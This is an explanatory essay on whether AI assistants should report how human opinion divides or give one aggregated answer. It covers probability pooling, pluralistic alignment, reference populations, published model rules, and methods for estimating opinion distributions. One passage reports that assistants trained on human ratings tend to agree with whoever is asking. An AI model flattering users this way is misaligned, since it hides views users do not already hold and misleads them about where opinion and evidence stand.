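# Should an AI assistant report the spread of human opinion or a single aggregated verdict?

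## What an assistant can report when people disagree

People often ask AI assistants questions on which other people disagree, such as whether a drug works, whether a war will spread, or whether a city should ban cars from its centre. An assistant can describe the spread of opinion, meaning how the members of some group divide among the possible answers, or it can give a verdict, meaning a single answer. Statisticians and forecasters have studied for decades how to merge several people's probabilities into one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want, later began to study how a model should treat differences in human opinion and values, a related problem they call pluralistic alignment.

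### One question, six answers

In the spring of 2011, American officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) retells one meeting that March from the journalist Mark Bowden's account. The CIA officer who led the search put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, and some were at 40% or 30%. President Obama complained that the discussion had brought him more confusion rather than more certainty, and he settled on about 50/50.

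If an assistant had collected the same figures and the president had asked it for an answer, it could give the full spread, listing every probability and the number of people who chose it. Or it could summarize them with a typical figure of, say, 80% and a range from 30% to 95%. The US Federal Reserve summarizes its officials' economic forecasts this way. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) reports that the June release covered 18 of the 19 people on the rate-setting committee (the new chair, Kevin Warsh, submitted nothing). The release gave the median, which is the middle forecast when all are ranked, along with the full range and a "central tendency", a narrower range that leaves out the extremes.

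The assistant could also calculate a pooled answer, a single probability that combines everyone's, for instance by averaging. It could give the modal (most common) answer, which here was about 80%. It could list the views without saying how many people held each: the compound might house bin Laden, another prominent terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Or it could give its own judgement of the evidence, as Obama did when he said 50%, a figure that Bowden doesn't attribute to any of the advisers.

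The pooled answer, the most common answer and the assistant's own judgement are all verdicts, and as this case shows, they can differ a good deal. If an assistant reports only "80%", that figure could be any of the three.

Reporting only the most common answer also often leaves out a large share of people. GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of questions from international opinion surveys, with the answers broken down by country. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of its question-country pairs, no answer has more than 60% support. In those cases, someone who hears only the most common answer misses the views of at least 40% of the population.

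### Credence, odds and log-odds

The advisers' percentages were credences, meaning the probabilities that people give to claims. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who use the older name "subjective probability", explain how to measure a credence with bets. A questioner offers someone a choice between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if a certain foreign leader falls from power by the end of the year. The second wins if the person draws a red marble blind from an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. Someone who prefers the urn thinks the leader's fall is at most 30% likely, while preferring the first bet implies at least 30%. The questioner then changes the mix of marbles until the person has no preference, and the share of red marbles at that point is the person's credence. Morell's 60% was therefore a statement about Morell's own beliefs, and the team leader's 95% could be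 just as honest.

They use urns again to argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. An analyst who finds 40% and 80% equally plausible is like someone drawing from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%, without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. They conclude that the range and the 60% are logically equivalent for choosing between courses of action. But the calculation needs weights, and an outsider who hears "40% to 80%" from a group may not know which end deserves more. The argument is also only about making choices, and the 60% doesn't show whether the experts agree.

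Odds express a credence p as the ratio p/(1 − p), the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. A credence of 50% has log-odds of zero, a claim and its denial are equally far from zero in opposite directions, and credences near 0% or 100% are far from zero. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, although it covers fewer percentage points, because it cuts the chance of being wrong from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

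Every report of opinion also needs a reference population, the group whose opinions the assistant reports, such as adults in one country or specialists in one field. In the Abbottabad case, that group was a roomful of officials. Some questions are resolvable, meaning an agreed observation will later settle them. The Abbottabad question was resolved when American forces raided the compound that May and found bin Laden there. Whether a city ought to ban cars is not resolvable, so if an assistant put a 70% probability on a ban being right, no later event could show whether that was a good estimate.

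### Two panels of experts

From here on, we compare methods using two invented examples. In the first, five experts each give a probability that a volcano will erupt within ten years.

| Expert | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| B | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| C | 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| D | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| E | 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

The five experts' estimates of the chance of an eruption range from 5% to 90%, with a median of 20% and a mean of 35%. No two experts chose the same number, so there is no modal probability. If the question is only whether an eruption is more likely than not, the most common answer is no, given by three of the five. An assistant could therefore answer "20%", "35%" or "probably not", and a reader would not learn from any of these answers that one expert thinks an eruption is very likely.

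The second example compares two groups of ten experts. In one group, all ten give 50%. In the other, five give 5% and five give 95%. The average is 50% for both groups, and any other symmetric formula also gives 50% for both. A formula is symmetric if it treats all the experts alike and treats the claim and its denial alike. If the question is reversed ("will the volcano stay quiet?"), every 5% in the split group becomes 95% and every 95% becomes 5%, so the group has the same set of numbers as before. A symmetric formula must then give the claim and its denial the same probability, and since the two add up to 100%, each gets 50%. The same reasoning applies to the unanimous group, where every 50% stays the same.

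Nobody in the first group claims to know what the volcano will do, while everyone in the second is nearly sure, and five of them will turn out to have put 95% on the wrong outcome. Anyone deciding whether to act now or investigate further might want to know which group the 50% came from.

### A share of people and a probability

"60% of people believe it" and "it is 60% likely" mean different things. Suppose six out of ten experts give a claim a 55% probability and the other four give it 10%. Then 60% of the experts believe the claim, meaning they think it more likely true than false, but the average probability across all ten is 37%. If all ten give it 60%, the average is 60% and all of them believe it.

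Most people encounter both kinds of number together in election forecasts, as a projected share of the vote and a chance of winning. If the projected share is m and the uncertainty around it has standard deviation s, the chance of winning a two-way race is roughly Φ((m − 50%)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A projected share of 55% means an 87% chance of winning if s is about 4.4 points, but only a 69% chance if s is 10 points.

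Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race, given as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. On average, respondents who read that their preferred candidate was heading for 55% of the vote expected 56.5%, while those who read the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, a landslide. Among people who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one percentage point of that chance, apparently confusing the two.

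Westwood and colleagues say that people do not make the reverse mistake of reading a vote share as a chance of winning. Their figures cast some doubt on this, since people who saw the 55% share estimated the candidate's chance of winning at 59.6% on average, far closer to the share than to the true 87%.

The pattern was much the same with a real election. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,934 people in France just before the first round of the 2022 presidential election, testing the effect of showing them parts of The Economist's forecast. These included projected vote shares and each candidate's probability of reaching the second round. People tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares without the forecast. Seeing projected shares lowered their guess for Emmanuel Macron by almost 5 points,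 bringing it closer to the truth, while seeing only probabilities raised it by about as much. When people saw both, the two effects cancelled out. But both kinds of number, especially together, made people better at naming the candidates who would go through. Each format helped with the question it was made for, which is a reason for an assistant to specify whether a percentage is a share of people or a probability.

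### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism that one might want from a model when people disagree. In Overton pluralism, a single response covers all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) In steerable pluralism, the model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when a user asks for it. In distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is.

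Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three aims with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their made-up figures, 50% of people want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. Under the Overton aim, the assistant sets out all three positions. Under the steerable aim, a user might ask it to put access for people with limited mobility first, and it would reason consistently from that priority. Under the distributional aim, its answers follow the same 50/30/20 split. Wu and Bodhwani insist that none of this means much until someone states whose preferences the model is supposed to match.

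An Overton answer, on its own, lists viewpoints without showing how many people hold each. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked Americans about gun control and found six distinct viewpoints. About 61% of participants thought stricter laws would reduce violence, and about 5% held a mixed position. A response that covers only these two views scores 2/6, or 0.33, when all views count equally, and about 0.66 when each is weighted by how many people hold it. (Across 60 questions, eight models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the equal count.) Even a list of all six would not show the reader which view had 61% support and which had 5%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that this can create false balance, making a lopsided dispute look even, and suggest stating the support for each answer alongside it.

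Whether distributional pluralism solves this depends on how the model matches the frequencies of opinion in a population. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can match a population by sampling a different answer in each conversation. If 1,000 residents each ask once, about 500 get an argument for broad expansion, 300 get one for exemptions and 200 get one for no change. Together the answers match the city's opinions, but no resident learns from a single answer that the city is divided. A resident would need nearly a hundred fresh conversations to find out that support for broad expansion is 50%, give or take ten points. If the assistant instead writes "about half of residents want broad expansion, three in ten want exemptions and two in ten want no change", every user gets the whole spread the first time.

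Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, make the same point about assistants in daily use. Researchers measure pluralism across a whole set of responses, but a user sees one response at a time. The problem is worse if the assistant tends to agree with whoever is asking, as earlier studies found in models trained on human ratings. Supporters and opponents of car-free streets then each get responses that agree with them, and the full set of responses can still match public opinion even though no user sees a view they didn't already hold.

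Sorensen and colleagues intended distributional pluralism for other uses, mainly simulating populations and testing survey questions, and they warn that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Chat assistants had already been moving away from distributional pluralism. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, contentious yes-or-no questions five times each. The raw model mostly took one side, which could change between attempts. The version that Meta had trained for chat gave both sides far more often, and its five answers were more alike.

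Stating the shares also has a weakness, because the model may get them wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) distinguishes between asking a model for one answer to a survey question, as a respondent would give it, and asking for a probability on every option. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating sampled answers and self-reported percentages as interchangeable. A model whose sampled answers closely match a population may still give the wrong percentages when a user asks how that population divides.

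## Sorting the question and choosing whose opinions count

Before an assistant collects opinions, it has to work out why people disagree, because that determines which kinds of answer make sense. It also has to decide whose opinions to report.

### Why people disagree

It helps to check first whether everyone is answering the same question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Two people who answer "1957" and "1963" can both be right, and they may agree about every event in between.

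Suppose 60% of a group say 1957 and 40% say 1963 because they understand a word in the question differently, and both dates are correct. If the assistant gives only the most common answer, it leaves out a correct date. If it averages the answers, it gets 1959, when nothing relevant happened. Even reporting the 60/40 split is misleading, because it makes the group appear to disagree about history. It is better for the assistant to give both dates and explain what each one marks, or to ask the user which event they mean.

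Chua and colleagues think such cases are common. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their responses, and if the training rewards only the top-rated response to each question, other good responses disappear. To see how often this might happen, they wrote prompts on topics that Malaysians argue about online and had AI models produce three responses to each. Three people from a pool of 20 Malaysians then marked each response as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted more than one response.

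This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response at random with a 65% probability, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. So the count could reflect either questions with several valid readings or participants who readily accept responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they read the questions in different ways.

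Once the meaning is clear, the assistant can consider whether the question is resolvable. The volcano from the previous section will either erupt within ten years or not, and the experts disagree because nobody yet has enough evidence. Every form of answer is open here. The assistant can list the five probabilities, give the median or calculate a pooled answer, and in ten years anyone can compare these with what happened. (A question about the sea level in 2150 is resolvable too, but nobody who asks it today is likely to see the forecast graded.)

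In other disputes, experts have the same evidence but disagree about what it shows. Economists who have read the same studies give different estimates of how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, partly because they disagree about which regions make a fair comparison. More studies of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement. An assistant can report how economists' views differ and why, or give the most common view and the share of economists who hold it. It could also average their probabilities, but nobody can check the result until economists agree on what would count as an answer.

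Two people may agree on all the facts about euthanasia, including how many patients ask for it and how often safeguards fail, and still disagree about whether the law should allow it because their values differ. On such a question, the assistant can set out the positions, the reasons for them and how many people hold each. The most common answer shows only which position is popular. Nobody could check whether pooling opinions had made the answer more accurate, because the question isn't resolvable. That is true even if moral questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, and even though a person can be 70% confident that euthanasia is permissible.

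People whose tastes differ usually don't think each other mistaken. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, uses the example of a user who likes anchovy ice cream. If 5% of people like it, a shop owner deciding what to stock would want to know that, but the figure is of little use to a customer who has already tried it. An assistant can simply chat about the flavour or ask what else the person enjoys.

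Most questions people argue about combine different kinds of question. Take whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Measurements before and after a trial would settle how much the air improves. Economists may dispute the effect on shops even after the trial, since trade changes for many reasons. How to weigh cleaner air against access for people who can't walk far is a matter of values, and whether a quiet street is pleasant or dull is a matter of taste. It's also unclear whether "cars" includes taxis and delivery vans. A single percentage would mix these together, so the assistant should split the question up. It could then forecast air quality, describe the economists' dispute about shops, and report how residents divide over what matters most.

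### Choosing the reference population

The type of question suggests whose opinions to report. For a question of fact, the obvious group is people who know the evidence, and for a law, it is the people who will live under it. Medical ethicists have usually thought about euthanasia for longer than most voters, which is a good reason to report their arguments but not to treat their answer as the public's.

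An assistant that chooses to report the public's opinion must also decide which public to count. Malaysia has policies that favour the Bumiputera, meaning Malays and other indigenous peoples. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 youth survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, in which 49% supported keeping these privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia, the part of the country on the island of Borneo, favoured equal treatment. An assistant using this survey could accurately report a nearly even split, a large majority for the privileges or a large majority for equal treatment, depending on whose answers it counted.

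The national figure is a weighted average of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

P(answer) = Σ w_g × P(answer | g),

where w_g is group g's share of the population and P(answer | g) is the share of that group who give the answer. In their invented example, two equally large groups support a proposal at 80% and 20%, so overall support is 50%, a figure that describes neither group. If the more favourable group made up 70% of the population, overall support would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, without anyone changing their mind. The formula works only if every person belongs to exactly one group. It can't combine the 73% and the 65% from Malaysia, because one describes an ethnic group and the other a region, and some people belong to both.

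Combining opinion from several countries requires deciding how much weight each country gets. Suppose 70% of adults support a treaty in a country with 90 million adults, and 20% support it in a country with 10 million. Support is 65% if every adult counts equally but 45% if every country does, so the choice of weights can turn a majority into a minority. Anyone who wants a single worldwide figure from the surveys in GlobalOpinionQA has to choose between these methods or find another.

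Deciding who counts as an expert has a similar effect. In the volcano example, suppose experts C, D and E have done fieldwork on this volcano, while A, B and C have published eruption forecasts. Both are sensible qualifications.

| Who counts as an expert | Range | Median | Mean | Think an eruption more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5% to 90% | 20% | 35% | 1 of 5 |
| Those with fieldwork there (C, D, E) | 20% to 90% | 50% | 53% | 1 of 3 |
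| Those with published forecasts (A, B, C) | 5% to 20% | 10% | 12% | 0 of 3 |

A user could hear 12% or 53% depending on how the assistant defines the group, which it may never mention. The narrowest definition isn't always best, since people often choose a specialty because they already have a view about it. A survey of theologians would find more belief in God than a survey of physicists, but that gap alone wouldn't show that theologians have better evidence. A very broad definition, though, includes people who know little about the question. When two reasonable definitions give very different results, as they do here, the assistant can report both and say how it chose each group.

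### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Two of the largest AI companies have published rules that cover some of these decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sorts questions into matters of fact, personal preference and morality. On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On questions of preference, it should chat and respect the user's tastes. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

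OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. This exception doesn't depend on surveys, so the answer would stay the same even if a majority somewhere approved of slavery. OpenAI also wants a plain answer to questions with no serious opposing view, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

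When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This guards against false balance, but OpenAI doesn't ask the model to state how many people hold each view. Its sample answer on whether to tax the wealthy more is an Overton answer in the previous section's terms, with a paragraph of arguments on each side and no figures for how many voters or economists support each.

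In a sample answer for a user who insists that the assistant pick a side, the assistant flips an imaginary coin and announces "YES". This is a verdict, but it contains no information about the evidence or anyone's opinion, and the joke makes that obvious.

Users can change an assistant's default of objectivity, but only by asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that overriding defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity takes an explicit instruction, so that they don't drift without anyone noticing. This matters for the choice of reference population because an assistant that guessed a user was Malay could otherwise present the 73% figure as what Malaysians think, and the user would have no way to notice the change of population.

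In the same post, OpenAI explains why it uses written rules at all. A capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics because there is a clear test of success. On ethical questions, OpenAI argues, intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. This is close to the distinction between resolvable questions and conflicts of values, though disputes among experts fall somewhere between the two.

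OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). For instance, a user who asks why scientists can't agree on whether the Earth is flat has assumed a dispute that doesn't exist, and an assistant that looked for two sides would make the mistake worse.

The larger revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganized the whole document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version keeps objectivity as a strong default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two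 versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He finds them "philosophically and practically similar", and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as an attempt to shape character, and OpenAI's document as rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Claude therefore has to judge whether a consensus exists, on factual and moral questions alike, whereas an assistant following OpenAI's rule first decides what type of question it has and then how much attention each view deserves.

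### When experts and the public disagree

Consider how these rules would work on a harder question. A user asks whether their country should ban genetically modified crops. Suppose that 90% of the relevant scientists think food from these crops is as safe as other food, that 60% of the public think it is less safe, and that 55% of the public want a ban. (These figures are invented.)

Whether the crops are safe is a factual question, so under OpenAI's rule for such questions the model should favour the scientists' position, which has the strongest scientific support. Whether to ban the crops also depends on values. People who accept that the food is safe may still object to a few companies controlling the seed supply, or to altering plants in this way at all. On these questions of value, the model should present the arguments and stay neutral.

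It is hard to decide how much space to give the public's worries about safety, because OpenAI wants the attention a view gets to follow its acceptance and evidential support but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The worries deserve about 60% of the discussion of safety if it is the public's, and about 10% if it is the scientists'. Nothing in the rule supports giving the two figures equal weight and averaging them to 35%, even if the scientists' 90% is treated as a measure of the evidence. Nobody would expect an assistant to count words this precisely, but a user who reads an answer that is mostly about risks will come away with a different impression from one who reads a single sentence about them.

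Anthropic's rule has the same problem, because its wording doesn't settle which group's opinions matter. Among the scientists, 90% agreement probably counts as an empirical consensus, so Claude could say that the food is safe without presenting a second perspective. Among the public there is no consensus, so the rule would call for several perspectives. The wording also doesn't settle whether consensus requires 75%, 90% or 99% agreement. If Claude treats the ban as a single question, the lack of moral consensus means that it should present multiple perspectives, and these may include the safety worries despite the scientific agreement. Claude can avoid this by splitting the question, so that the scientific agreement applies to safety and the moral disagreement applies to the ban.

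A sensible answer under either set of rules would say that nine in ten of these scientists think the food is as safe as other food and that most of the public disagree, then discuss the other reasons for and against a ban. But neither set requires those figures, and without them the user can't tell that the scientists and the public differ.

The boundary of OpenAI's exception for human rights is also unclear. Many people think the death penalty violates the right to life, and many others think it is a just punishment. If the exception applies, the assistant should say that executions are wrong, and otherwise it should stay neutral. Genocide and slavery are easy examples because hardly anyone now defends them, so they don't help with cases where people disagree about whether a fundamental right is at stake.

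### What users ask for

Companies could also leave some of these decisions to users, so it matters what users want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short answers from PRISM, a survey of people in 75 countries. Respondents had to imagine that they were instructing an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

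Most of those who wanted truthfulness just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained further, some wanted the assistant to gather information from all sides so they could make up their own minds. Others asked for reliable sources, and one preferred facts that are "the consensus of groups of experts". A smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking, and some wanted the truth even when it is unpopular.

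Each of these people would want a different answer about genetically modified crops. The respondent who asked for expert consensus would be satisfied with the scientists' 90%, while those who wanted all sides would also want to know why most of the public disagree. People who value unpopular truths might be most interested in the 10% of scientists who dissent. One respondent insisted that an assistant give multiple worldviews "equal weight", which conflicts with OpenAI's rule on proportionate attention. Training an assistant to be "truthful" therefore doesn't settle what it should report, because people with different ideas of truthfulness would reward different responses.

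*PRISM-X* (2026) groups people's preferences more finely, with separate categories for factual truth, not lying, admitting uncertainty and presenting multiple viewpoints. An assistant could do well on one and badly on another. It could give a wrong verdict without lying, or list every viewpoint accurately without admitting how unsure it is about which is right.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 10% of respondents asked for different sources, multiple viewpoints or respect for all cultures, some of them only where "there is no consensus". A finding more relevant to verdicts is that 18% objected to AI influencing people's opinions or being biased, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The answers averaged 40 words and covered everything from politeness to safety, so they show what came to mind first, and the 90% who didn't ask for these things may still care about hearing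 several viewpoints. A question that offered people a verdict, a range of views or both might produce very different numbers.

The percentages are also approximate because the categories required judgement. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the respondents were English-speaking online workers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) dates the PRISM data to late 2023, when assistants invented facts more often than they do now. The strong demand for accuracy may partly reflect that.

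Many respondents also attached conditions to their requests, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user". This fits OpenAI's approach of setting defaults that users can change. A user who wants only the specialists' view, or only the opinion of people in their own country, can ask for it. But the assistant still needs a default for everyone who doesn't ask, and these answers don't show which default most people would choose.

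## Estimating the spread of opinion

Once an assistant has chosen a reference population, it needs to find out how opinion in that population is divided. It can look up a survey, use probabilities that researchers have collected from experts, or make its own estimate.

### Surveys and expert panels

A good recent survey is usually the best source, because it records what people answered. Its figures are still subject to several kinds of error, of which sampling error is the easiest to calculate. If a pollster questions n people at random and a share p of them give some answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and a 50% share, that is about 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 100 respondents and the same share, it is about 10 points, so breakdowns by age or religion are much less reliable than the national figure.

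In the Malaysian youth survey from the previous section, support for the Bumiputera's privileges and support for equal treatment were one point apart. Even if 1,000 people had answered, the margin of error on that gap would be about 6 points. An assistant could fairly call young Malaysians evenly divided, but it couldn't tell which answer was more common.

The formula also assumes that people who respond are like people who don't. Gong, Sanders and Schneier warn in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) that far more people now refuse or ignore surveys. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that US polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in both 2016 and 2020. Surveying more people doesn't fix this error if the same kinds of people keep declining.

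The wording of a question also affects the answers. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks some people whether the government spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Far more say yes to the second. An assistant that reports either figure should include the exact wording of the question.

Opinions also change. Suppose 40% of a country supported a policy in 2012 and support then rose by 2 points a year. By 2026, 68% would support it, but an assistant relying on the 2012 survey would still report minority support. Researchers also use old surveys to grade language models' estimates of opinion. GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Global Attitudes Survey of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Demographic Pluralism* checks some of its estimates against Pew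 responses from as far back as 2002. A model that described today's opinions correctly could score lower on such a test.

For technical questions, researchers sometimes run an expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists individually for their credences. The volcano panel is an example. If its five members are the whole reference population, there is no sampling error. But if they stand in for several hundred volcanologists, five is too few to estimate the spread of opinion in the wider group with much precision. One of the five thinks an eruption more likely than not, and even if the five were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%. It is better to report "one of the five experts" than "20% of experts".

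### Measuring how wrong an estimate is

To compare ways of estimating opinion, researchers need a number for how far an estimate is from the real distribution. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the two, ignoring their signs, and halves the result:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|.

Suppose residents divide 50/30/20 over car-free streets, as in the earlier example, and an assistant estimates 40/40/20. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10, which means the estimate assigns the wrong answer to one resident in ten.

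Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)).

Both distances run from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common.

| Estimate (true figures 50/30/20) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal thirds | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

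Dividing the residents equally among the three answers requires no knowledge of the city, but it estimates the spread of opinion much more accurately than assigning everyone the most common answer.

Neither distance accounts for the order of the answers. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", both penalize confusing strong agreement with mild agreement as much as confusing it with strong disagreement. Some researchers therefore prefer earth mover's distance, which penalizes an error more when the two answers are further apart on the scale.

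### Asking a model for the figures

Many questions have no survey data, so an assistant can only estimate the figures or admit that it has none. Researchers have three main ways of getting an estimate from a language model. They can ask it for percentages, such as the share of Democrats who would choose each option. They can ask it the same question many times, telling it to answer as a Democrat, and count the answers. Or they can read its token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates the probability of every possible next token. If it has to reply A, B or C, the probabilities of those three letters can serve as the estimate.

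When a model replies immediately with a letter chosen according to the token probabilities, the frequencies of its repeated answers approximate those probabilities, with some random error.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed that token probabilities can be misleading. They told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads, then asked for one flip. The token probability of heads should have matched the figure in the prompt, but it was often far off. The same models did not show this mismatch when they stated the probability or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

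They then tested five models on GlobalOpinionQA, on people's interest in various books, and on OpinionQA, a set of questions Pew has asked Americans. GPT-4's average total variation distance was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote a string of 30 answers, and 0.55 for its token probabilities. Spreading people equally over the options, which takes no knowledge of the group, was more accurate than the token probabilities, with a distance of 0.36.

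Asking for percentages also worked better in more recent experiments. Gong and colleagues took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to state the group's percentages, and also had it answer 20 times as a member of the group. The stated percentages were closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of cases. The 20 answers were often identical, which made groups look far more united than they were. Identical answers helped only when a group was nearly unanimous.

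The errors in the stated percentages were also fairly predictable. The question and the group together explained about half of the variation in the size of these errors, and estimates were worse for conservatives than for moderates. The errors in the repeated answers weren't predictable at all. An assistant that states percentages could use the patterns in its errors to decide when it most needs a real survey.

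*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, testing eight methods on ten open models with 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys. Asking models for percentages matched groups' opinions best or nearly best, while using token probabilities often did worse. One survey covered the 2025 German election and was probably too recent for the models to have seen, so memory alone can't explain the results. Having models reason before answering didn't consistently help.

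Ahnert and colleagues also reversed the order of the options and replaced the option letters with their full text, neither of which should change anyone's opinion. They scored how often a model's preferred answer stayed the same, from 0 (chance) to 1 (always). The largest models scored 0.60 with stated percentages and 0.27 with token probabilities.

Stated percentages are also flawed, because they spread opinion too evenly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured this with entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means all answers are equally common. Human opinion averaged 0.75 across the paper's three datasets. The stated percentages of six models averaged 0.85, while their token probabilities averaged only 0.32.

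An estimate that is too even can make a model look better informed than it is. Liu and colleagues asked one open model for percentages without naming a country, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how well the figures matched opinion there. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, so an even estimate came close.

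For 37% of World Values Survey questions, the stated percentages and the token probabilities also gave different most common answers. Neither method was consistently closer to the real most common answer. An assistant might therefore state that 45% of a country prefers A and 35% prefers B, then choose B when a user asks it to answer as a typical citizen.

Even with the better method, large errors remain. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant the model did no better than predicting an even spread across the possible answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Newer models probably do better, since scores rose with model size and correlated strongly with general knowledge. Still, an assistant that has to estimate should say so, and "roughly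 half" is more honest than "48%".

### Majority-default collapse

*Demographic Pluralism* uses the term majority-default collapse for estimates that put nearly all the weight on one answer when many people prefer others. If an assistant estimates 95/3/2 for the city whose residents split 50/30/20, it gets the most common answer right but leaves out almost half the residents. A test that checked only the most common answer would not detect this error.

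No answer has more than 60% support in 56.8% of the paper's 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. The share is 41.8% in a set of health questions that Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) selected for *VITAL*. Both figures include questions on which 51% to 60% of people agree, so they overstate how often no answer has a majority.

To avoid collapse, the method divides a population into groups before estimating opinions. It always uses age and gender, and it uses a language model to determine whether education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. It estimates the size of each combined group by multiplying the shares of people with each trait, which it takes from public statistics. If half of adults are women and 20% of adults have degrees, it assumes that 10% of adults are women with degrees, which is wrong if one sex is more likely to have a degree. The language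 model then removes implausible combinations.

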